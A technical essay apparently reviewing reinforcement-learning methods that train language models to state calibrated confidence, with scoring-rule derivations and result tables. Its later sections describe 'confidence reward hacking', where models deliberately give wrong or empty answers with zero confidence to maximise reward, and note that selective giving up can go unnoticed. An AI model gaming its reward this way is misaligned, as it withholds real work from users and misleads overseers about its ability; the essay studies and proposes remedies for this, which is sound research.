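The model first answers a trivia question. The training program then places the question and this answer in the model's input, so the answer can no longer change, and the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). The program divides this number by 10 to get a probability c, grades the answer, and gives a reward of ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm, makes the model more likely to state numbers that received a higher reward than expected, while limiting how much any one update can change the model.

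Assumption 3, that the reporter cannot influence the event, holds here because the answer is already right or wrong when the model states its confidence, and the reward reinforces only the tokens of that statement. If the model were also rewarded for its choice of answer, it could get the maximum reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating confidence 0, since the log score gives this the same reward as a right answer with confidence 10. The next section discusses this problem.

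The method doesn't require the model to have a high score as its goal. Suppose a model's answers about minor battles are right 30% of the time, and it can distinguish such questions from others. Stating 3 on these questions earns −0.611 on average, and stating 9 earns −1.643. PPO will make 3 more common, whatever the model would have stated before. The program doesn't need to be given the 30% figure, because it emerges from many answers that are each right or wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues see this as the main advantage over earlier methods, which first estimated a confidence for each answer and then trained the model to copy the estimate, including its errors.

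They also rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1 and applied a penalty of 3 to replies in the wrong format. Neither change affects which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward, because the rescaling is linear and the penalty doesn't depend on the number stated.

### What the training achieved

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, although only 63% of its answers were right. Training left accuracy at 63% but cut the model's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859.

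The rise in AUROC is the more impressive result, because a model that stated 6 for every question would have had an ECE of about 0.03 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The trained model used a much wider range of numbers, and it usually gave higher numbers to right answers than to wrong ones.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. They also repeated the experiment on four other models.

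| Model | ECE before | ECE after RL | ECE of the probe | AUROC before | AUROC after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.677 | 0.879 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.562 | 0.865 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.582 | 0.893 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.907 |

The probe had a lower ECE on every model, though on Llama-3-8B the difference was within the margin of error. RL has the practical advantage that users can read the confidence in the model's output, without access to its internal activity. On Llama-3-8B, RL also separated right from wrong answers better than the probe, whose AUROC was 0.817.

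Qwen-2.5-3B ended with the highest AUROC in the table and the worst ECE. Its stated confidence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it differed from the observed accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. Moving each confidence level closer to the observed accuracy would have raised the model's log score on the test questions, so the model had not reached the optimum that the theorem describes. Either PPO had not corrected the error during training, or the confidence levels matched the accuracy on the training questions but not on new ones.

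A weak training signal may have contributed. An average error of 0.148 lowers the expected log score by at least 2 × 0.148², or 0.044. After the rescaling, that is about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the noise from individual right and wrong answers can easily hide. But Llama-3-8B did well with the same reward, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gibbs' inequality shows which report is best, but it doesn't guarantee that a training run will find it.

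The guarantee also doesn't cover questions unlike those in training, since the model has never been rewarded on them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the Llama model trained on trivia on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MedQA (medical exams) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after, a difference well within the margin of error. AUROC rose on both, but only to about 0.66 on MedQA and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA.

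On CommonsenseQA, training probably turned overconfidence into underconfidence. The trained model got 71.6% of the questions right, so stating full confidence (10) every time would have given it an ECE of 0.284. Its actual ECE was 0.293, which is possible only if it was underconfident in some of its answers. It probably learned to state low confidence on hard trivia and kept doing so on easier questions.

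Training also worked for questions with several answers, where the model states a confidence for each answer. On QAMPARI, a set of such questions, only about a quarter of the model's answers were right. Training on these questions cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. AUROC improved less, from 0.605 to 0.695.

### Clipping the score

A model that may state 0 or 10 will sometimes be wrong when it does, and a single infinite penalty would wreck a training run. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip the reported probability, counting 0 as 0.001 and 10 as 0.999. (The formula in their appendix leaves a wrong answer at confidence 10 with the logarithm of zero, but their text describes clipping at both ends, and the calculations below assume it.)

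Clipping reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 leaves the logarithmic score proper, but no longer strictly proper. An honest report still has the best expected score when the model's probability lies within that range. If the probability lies outside it, the honest report ties with any other report beyond the same limit.

A slightly different clip breaks the guarantee. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, a study that trained a model to forecast world events, consider a score that raises only the probability of the outcome that occurred to a floor of 0.001. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.0005. The two reports earn, on average:

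- Honest report of 0.0005: 0.9995 ln 0.9995 + 0.0005 ln 0.001
- Report of 0: 0.9995 ln 1 + 0.0005 ln 0.001

The second terms are equal, because the floor replaces both 0.0005 and 0 with 0.001 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 0 gets the full reward for certainty, while the honest one loses a little. Reporting 0 therefore scores about 0.0005 higher on average. With Rewarding Doubt's clip the two would tie, because both would be scored as if they had given a probability of 0.999 that the event wouldn't happen.

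The gain in this example is trivial, but the problem grows with the floor. With a floor of 0.001, reporting 0 scores better on average than reporting the true chance whenever that chance is below about 0.0027. If an engineer more worried about large penalties chose a floor of 0.05, claiming certainty would score better on average than honesty whenever the model's probability of being right exceeded about 87%. Many answers to easy questions would exceed that threshold, so the reward would encourage the overconfidence it was meant to correct. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using the Brier score, which needs no floor.

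### A scale with eleven levels

A model that can state only whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't report a probability of 0.96. Its expected score rises as the report approaches the true probability from either side, so its best choice is always one of the two neighboring levels, here 9 and 10. Under the log score, the best level isn't always the nearer one.

The rewards show why. The table assumes that Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled the clipped log score linearly.

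| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 adds 0.03 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts 1.33 if it is wrong. This raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 97.8% chance of being right, or odds of about 44 to 1. A model with a 96% chance of being right therefore does better on average by reporting 9, although 96% is closer to 10. The effect almost disappears lower on the scale. The boundary between 8 and 9 is at 85.5%, close to the midpoint of 85%.

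The top boundary depends on the clipping value. It would be 96.0% if 10 counted as 0.99, and 99.1% if 10 counted as 0.999999. On a scale with eleven levels, the clipping value therefore determines how sure the model must be before it should say 10, and a smaller value makes 10 rarer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping has a negligible effect when the clipping value is small enough, but that is true on a fine scale, where clipping affects only extreme reports.

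A model trained perfectly on this reward could therefore still show some miscalibration when measured. If every answer marked 9 had a 97% chance of being right, the model would appear seven points underconfident on those answers, even though 9 is the report the reward favors. Readers can correct for this by treating a 9 as a probability between 85.5% and 97.8%.

### The probability that the grader will approve

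A fallible grader shifts the best report from the true probability, p, to the probability that the grader will mark the answer right. If the grader passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones, that is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. The best report is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35. With this grader, the best report is never below 20% or above 95%, even when the model is certain. Researchers typically measure ECE with the same grader, so a model that reported 35% for such answers would appear perfectly calibrated even though only 20% of them are right.

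Bani-Harouni and colleagues graded TriviaQA answers by word overlap. Their program compares the answer with each accepted reference and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The answer passes if its best score is above 0.5. This allows for small differences in wording, but it can also pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. If the reference is "John Quincy Adams", the answer "John Adams" scores 0.8 and passes, although John Adams was a different president. If the only reference is "Paris", the answer "the city of Paris" scores 0.4 and fails.

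The ECE of 0.023 thus measures agreement with the word-overlap rule. How far that differs from agreement with the truth depends on how often the rule errs, which their results don't show. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea for a related rule, which matches an answer against TriviaQA's accepted wordings. In a small audit, Meyer and colleagues put 100 TriviaQA questions to two recent models and checked by hand every answer that the rule had marked wrong. The rule had wrongly rejected four of one model's 90 right answers and three of the other's 91. In one case the reference answer was wrong, giving the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. After the corrections and the removal of one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88%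 to 91.9% for the other. Meyer and colleagues didn't check the answers that the rule had marked right, so the audit can't show how many wrong answers it accepted.

Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale. Suppose a grader fails 4.4% of right answers, as in the first model's case, and the language model is certain of its answer. The answer then has a 95.6% chance of passing, below the 97.8% needed to justify a 10. The best report is therefore 9, and even on questions as easy as the capital of France, training would teach the model never to report a 10.

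Graders can also make systematic errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that widely used measures based on word overlap have biases that distort comparisons between methods of estimating confidence. Human checks of 450 replies showed that the problem came partly from the length of the answers. A model trained with such a grader would learn the same bias. The same study found that language models used as judges agreed best with people. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could use such a judge. This would probably be an improvement, but the model would then learn to predict the judge's verdicts.

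### Training the confidence token directly

RL is slow here because each attempt gives the reward for only the number the model stated. If the model states 9 and the answer is wrong, PPO makes 9 less likely, but the update doesn't directly show whether 3 would have been better. Yet the reward for every possible number is easy to calculate once the answer is graded.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact. After the model answers a question and starts to state its confidence, the program reads the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of the Brier scores for those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For instance, if the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "50%" a probability of 0.4, and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.586. An RL algorithm would have to estimate this average penalty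 by sampling many numbers. The program calculates it exactly, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust all the probabilities at once.

Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest to the true chance of being right. If the chance is 66.7%, the best output is always "67%". The expected loss is a weighted average of the levels' expected Brier scores, so putting all the weight on the best level minimizes it. The best level is the nearest one because the expected Brier score grows with the squared distance from the true chance. The best answer changes from one level to the next exactly at the midpoint between them, and the loss needs no clipping, unlike the log score on eleven levels. The loss also differs from the pretraining loss, which rewards a model for writing each number as often as people do.

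Training took four minutes on four graphics processors, with 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually need several steps of reasoning. A training run for Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one processor of the same type. The two projects used different data and models, so the loss doesn't account for the whole difference, but sampling one number at a time clearly takes a lot of computation.

The results resemble those of Rewarding Doubt and are similarly uneven. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen answered about 29% of the questions correctly, so it remained severely overconfident despite training on a proper loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model's architecture and how the optimization proceeds.

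Training Llama-3.1-8B to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 gave an ECE of 0.061, against 0.041 with percentages, so the coarser scale raised calibration error by only 0.02.

Llama's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points across all five test sets, even though the Brier loss applied only to the confidence token. The same parameters produce the answers and the confidence, so training the confidence can also affect the answers. This side effect differs from deliberate wrong answers because the loss doesn't reward the model for being less accurate.

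### Did training reveal a belief or create one?

Two explanations fit these results. The model may already have had a probability for each answer and learned to state it. Or it may have learned during training to estimate a new probability from features that predict whether an answer is right, such as the question's topic or obscurity.

Some evidence shows that the model had information about which of its answers were reliable before training. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that the untrained Llama-3-8B's average token probability for its answers had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.586 for its stated confidence. Agreement among ten sampled answers reached 0.821, and the probe, which reads the activity of an untrained model, did about as well. So training had to connect the number the model writes to this information, but didn't have to supply most of the information itself.

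Training a model to state its confidence in numbers can also improve the confidence it states in words. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give its confidence as a percentage, then asked it to describe its confidence as high, medium or low. Its average AUROC across five test sets was 0.651, against 0.572 for the untrained model. The improvement wouldn't have carried over to words if the model had only learned to write particular numerals.

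But a model can judge which answers are reliable without self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to state confidence in the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. Llama's average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 when GPT-4o rated its own answers, and its AUROC was also higher. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so it must have relied on the questions and answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, which had no such training.

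In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training both models. They trained Llama-3-70B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. A Qwen model of similar size, trained on the same task, was right 78.2% of the time. They also trained a small Qwen model on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Llama-3.1-8B's successes better than a copy of the same Qwen model trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's record, with an AUROC of 0.890 against 0.857. They conclude that estimating confidence is a general skill, learned from records of past successes and failures, and doesn't rely on introspection.

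This conclusion goes slightly too far for factual questions. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's activity can predict another's success. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested probes on questions that one model answered correctly and another didn't. Probes that read a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% over probes that read another model's on factual questions, including TriviaQA, but no advantage on mathematics. The paper suggests that a model's activity shows whether it has managed to retrieve a particular fact from memory, which a probe reading another model can't detect.

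A model trained on trivia could therefore draw on some private information, but most of what it needs is available to any capable observer. During training, the p in Gibbs' inequality is how often the grader passes answers that the model can't tell apart. If a model believed that certain answers were 90% likely to be right and the grader passed 60% of them, the reward would push it to state 60%. The model might revise its belief, or it might keep the belief and learn to write 60% anyway. It would earn the same reward and have the same ECE either way, but its report would be honest only if it had revised its belief.

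## Rewarding confidence when the model also chooses the answer

Rewarding Doubt trained only the model's stated confidence in an answer it could no longer change. Developers would often rather train the answers and the confidence together. They use RL for correct answers to teach models to reason through hard problems, but it tends to make the models overconfident. A single reward for the whole reply could improve both. But the model can then influence whether its answer is correct, which is the event that decides its score, so Assumption 3 fails.

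### Why giving up can pay

Suppose developers reward the whole reply with the log score of its stated confidence and nothing else. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its expected reward is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is minus the entropy, the U-shaped curve described earlier, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is 0 or 1. Gibbs' inequality compares different reports for the same p, so it doesn't determine which p is best. A model that chooses its answer also has some choice of p.

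The model may be unable to raise p to 1 on a hard question, but it can easily lower p to 0 by writing "Unknown" or gibberish. If it then states a confidence of 0, it earns the maximum reward of 0, the same as for a right answer with full confidence. An honest attempt earns −0.611 on average when the model has a 30% chance of being right, and −0.199 when it has a 95% chance. Giving up therefore earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every question where the model has any doubt. The Brier score has the same flaw, because an honest reporter's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is also 0 when p is 0 or 1.

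The score still yields truthful reports, even when the answers are worthless. A model that writes "Unknown" and gives it zero probability of being correct is reporting truthfully and is perfectly calibrated.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior confidence reward hacking, meaning that the model answers wrongly on purpose, with confidence near zero, because that earns a higher reward. "On purpose" doesn't have to mean the model has a plan. If it occasionally writes "Unknown" with confidence 0 and this earns more than its real attempts, RL will make such replies more common.

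### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They ran the most extensive tests on Qwen 2.5 3B, using four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems, and DeepMath's are harder. HotpotQA supplies ten passages with each question, and the model needs two of them to answer it. HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the ten passages. Easy questions are missing two irrelevant passages, medium questions are missing one of the passages the model needs, and hard questions are missing both needed passages, so the model has to rely on memory.

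The program converted each stated number n to a probability of (n + 0.5)/101. A confidence of 0 counted as 1/202, or about 0.5%, so no penalty was infinite.

Training Qwen on the log score alone reduced its accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset, with at most three right answers in 10,000. Training it on the Brier score alone did the same. On BigMath, the model trained on the log score had the lowest expected calibration error in the comparison, 0.005, because it was almost always wrong and stated a confidence of 0.

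The obvious remedy is to add a reward for correct answers that doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues added 1 to the log score for right answers, which makes the expected reward for an honest attempt p minus the entropy. If p is 0.3, this is 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.311, while giving up still earns about 0. At that confidence, even a right answer earns less than giving up, because its reward is 1 + ln 0.3 = −0.204. A wrong answer earns ln 0.7 = −0.357.

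Giving up earns a higher reward than answering honestly until p exceeds about 0.648. As p rises from 0, the honest reward first falls to a minimum of −0.313 at p = 0.269, then climbs. A model with a 40% chance of being right would therefore earn more by improving to 45%, but still more by giving up. What it learns may depend on which of these changes it happens to try.

Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer minus twice the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model then does better by giving up. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with each reward.

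| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness reward only | Correctness plus log score | Correctness plus double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| BigMath, medium | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| BigMath, hard | 0.323 | 0.275 | 0.319 |
| DeepMath, easy | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepMath, medium | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepMath, hard | 0.419 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 0.627 | 0.202 | 0.530 |
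| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 0.425 | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 0.210 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.647 | 0.651 |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory best. With the log score, accuracy fell by about two-thirds on easy questions and by nine-tenths on hard ones. With the double Brier term, which has a lower threshold, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by just over half on hard ones. The model gave up more often on questions it was less likely to answer correctly, as the thresholds predict.

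In theory, a model with an average 32% chance of solving BigMath's hard problems should give up on most of them under either reward, but accuracy hardly changed. This may be because giving up everywhere is easier to learn than giving up selectively. Accuracy fell sharply on the two datasets where a model trained only for correctness gets less than about half the questions right. On those datasets, giving up everywhere lowers the reward only slightly or even raises it. On BigMath and HotpotQA, such a model gets about two-thirds right. But Qwen started its training on BigMath with an accuracy of only 25%, so its initial success rate can't explain why its accuracy held up. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

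Selective giving up is also harder to notice than a total collapse. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some of the harder questions, because its gains on the others outweigh the losses.

### A correctness reward that works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a combination that removes the incentive to give up. Their method, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. With confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

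p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The first term, p², is the average score for an honest report, and it rises with p. The second term is the loss from misreporting, which disappears when q equals p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, an honest report scores 0.09 on average, giving up scores 0, and claiming 90% scores −0.27.

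Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their own version of HotpotQA, which had missing passages. For each question, the model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong and stated its confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA questions that came with both relevant passages, and on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. The table compares the trained model with several alternatives. One of these is a separate model of the same size, trained to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness.

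| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, then Brier reward for confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
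| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| RLCR with log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the correctness reward alone. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model wasn't merely stating its average accuracy every time. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when asked to write one.

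The improvement was weaker on the six unfamiliar datasets, where ECE was still 0.21, about half that of the base model. It was also weaker for some models. For Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward alone.

The fourth row of the table shows a test of the solution from the previous section, which applies the reward only to the confidence and the analysis before it. This protected accuracy, but the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. They also applied the Brier reward to the same model's entire reply. The model had already learned to answer well, but its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

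The last row replaces the Brier score in RLCR with the log score, the combination that made Tan and colleagues' model give up. Here accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. The larger model may have been less prone to giving up, but the test may also have failed to detect some of it. Every HotpotQA test question came with both relevant passages, while a third of the training questions were missing one and another third were missing both. The incentive to give up would have been strongest on questions with missing passages, which the HotpotQA test didn't include.

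Damani and colleagues did see a collapse on an artificial task designed to keep the model uncertain. An unknown random process picks one of five options, each with a fixed probability. The model is given zero to five past draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. If it is very unsure, it may answer −1 with confidence 0. With the Brier version of the reward, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 almost every time.

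### When a reward is safe

Damani and colleagues proved that a correctness reward of some finite size makes any bounded proper score safe. They warned against the log score because its penalties can be infinite, but Tan and colleagues' more general condition shows that the distinction between bounded and unbounded scores is not quite the right one.

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with probability p of being right expects

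W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

To see whether better answers pay more, differentiate this with respect to p:

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p).

The last two terms add up to the rate at which the expected reward changes as the report moves away from p. If the score is proper, reporting p maximizes the expected reward, so this rate is zero and W′(p) = f(p) − g(p). An honest model therefore gets a higher expected reward from an answer that is more likely to be right exactly when a right answer with confidence p is rewarded more than a wrong answer with the same confidence.

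Under a proper score, the reward for a right answer, f, never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, never rises. The difference f − g is therefore smallest near zero confidence. If f is at least as large as g there, the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

Even with 1 added for correctness, the log score can reward a wrong answer far more than a right one. At the lowest confidence in Tan and colleagues' experiment, a right answer earns 1 + ln(1/202) = −4.31, while a wrong one earns −0.005. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, f(c) − g(c), is 2c, which is never negative. Doubling the Brier term changes this gap to 4c − 1, which is negative when confidence is below 25%. The doubled version is still bounded, so boundedness alone doesn't stop a wrong answer from earning more than a right one. The reward for correctness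 must also be large enough.

The reward doesn't have to be bounded either. Tan and colleagues tested a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid, which is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward for reporting c is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p, so the reward is strictly proper. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1, as it does under the log score. But at any c, the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by −ln(1 − c), which is never negative, so the model never gains by deliberately answering wrong.

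An infinite penalty for a confident wrong answer is therefore harmless in this respect. The problem is a large penalty for a right answer given with low confidence, because it makes an attempt with a small chance of success worse than no attempt. Damani and colleagues' proof contains the correct condition, which is an upper limit on how much worse the calibration term can be for a right answer than for a wrong one at the same confidence. The hybrid meets this condition.

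The condition also shows how to repair the log score. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the lowest possible report was 1/202. If developers multiply the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and add 1 for a right answer, a right answer with that report scores exactly 0. A wrong one scores slightly less than 0, so the model always does better on average by trying to answer correctly. On a continuous scale, clipping the confidence at both ends makes the same repair possible. With the clip of 0.001 used in Rewarding Doubt, the correctness reward would have to be at least ln 999, or about 6.9, times the weight of the log score. A clip of 0.000001 would require 13.8 times the weight, so even a very small clip needs only a moderate correctness reward.

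This repair makes calibration a smaller part of the total reward. When a model has a 70% chance of being right but claims 90%, its expected reward falls by 0.154 under the full log score but only 0.029 under the reduced one. Under RLCR, it falls by 0.04.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to replies that list several answers, such as possible diagnoses for a patient, each with its own confidence. The model earns 1 for every right answer and loses the average of the answers' Brier scores. With three answers, each Brier score is weighted by one third, so a right answer still adds more to the reward than a wrong one at any confidence. When a question has only one right answer, a separate formatting reward encourages the model to keep its confidences from adding up to more than 1.

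### Safe rewards can still differ

Three of the four rewards below satisfy Tan and colleagues' condition in full, and the fourth, the reduced log score, satisfies it for every report the model can make. Giving up earns about 0 under all four, but they differ in how much an honest attempt earns.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness plus reduced log score | RLCR | Brier-log hybrid |
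|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.250 | 0.153 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.585 | 0.490 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.670 |

In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, the choice of reward made little difference to accuracy. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the reduced log score answered 62.7% of easy questions, 42.0% of medium questions and 20.9% of hard questions correctly, almost the same as the model trained with the correctness reward alone. The model trained with RLCR's reward did about as well.

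The exception was DeepMath, where the hybrid's accuracy was much lower.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, medium | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.531 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| Correctness plus reduced log score | 0.533 | 0.406 | 0.426 |
| RLCR | 0.511 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.331 | 0.226 | 0.292 |

Confidence reward hacking can't explain the hybrid's result if the model is honest, because an honest model always earns more for better answers. A likelier explanation is that the incentive was too weak. When the model has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest attempt is worth only 0.050 under the hybrid, little more than a quarter of its value under the reduced log score. As in Rewarding Doubt, noise may have hidden such a small advantage.

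Overconfidence early in training could make this worse. The condition guarantees that an attempt earns more than giving up if the model reports its chance of being right honestly, but an untrained model doesn't report it honestly. Suppose it states 95% on problems that it gets right a quarter of the time, as Qwen did on BigMath before RL. An attempt then earns about −0.18 on average with the reduced log score, −0.43 with RLCR and −1.30 with the hybrid, while giving up still earns about 0. The model can avoid this loss by lowering its confidence or by giving up. If it learns to give up before it learns to lower its confidence, it may stop practising the problems. The hybrid penalises early attempts most and had the lowest accuracy on DeepMath, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

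When training falls short of the optimum, the choice among safe rewards also affects whether the stated confidence ends up too high or too low. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards that range from lenient to harsh on overconfidence. All are strictly proper, so in theory they favor the same report. On BigMath, however, the most lenient reward left Qwen's average confidence 18 percentage points above its accuracy, RLCR's reward left it 2 points above, and one of the harsher rewards left it 4 points below. A correctness reward alone, which doesn't depend on confidence, left it 32 points above.

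### Penalties that depend on a threshold

The rewards above are meant to stop a model from giving up. But people who use a model may want it to say "I don't know" when its answer is likely to be wrong. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that scoring models only on correct answers encourages them to guess. Their proposal, as Tan and colleagues describe it, sets a confidence threshold t and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 when the threshold is 50%, 3 when it is 75% and 9 when it is 90%.

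If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A model that maximizes its expected reward therefore answers when its chance exceeds the threshold and abstains when it doesn't. This differs from confidence reward hacking in that the developers or users choose the point at which giving up pays, and abstaining is an acceptable reply.

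A single threshold shows only whether the model's probability is above or below it. Damani and colleagues tested a related reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. When they later asked the model for numerical confidence, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of the model trained for correctness alone.

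Testing the model at several thresholds reveals more about its confidence than testing it at one. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the program has it answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it. Take thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and an answer with a 40% chance of being right. The expected score for answering is 0.333 at the 10% threshold, 0.143 at 30% and −0.2 at 50%. A model that states 40% answers at the first two thresholds and scores 0.476 on average. If it states 60%, it also answers at the 50% threshold and loses 0.2 on average. If it states 20%, it abstains at the 30% threshold and misses out on 0.143.

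With a continuous range of thresholds, any misreport leads to a wrong decision somewhere between c and p, so the only best report is c = p. The total reward is a strictly proper score. Developers can give some thresholds more weight than others, and as long as every part of the range has some weight, the score remains strictly proper. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

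f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

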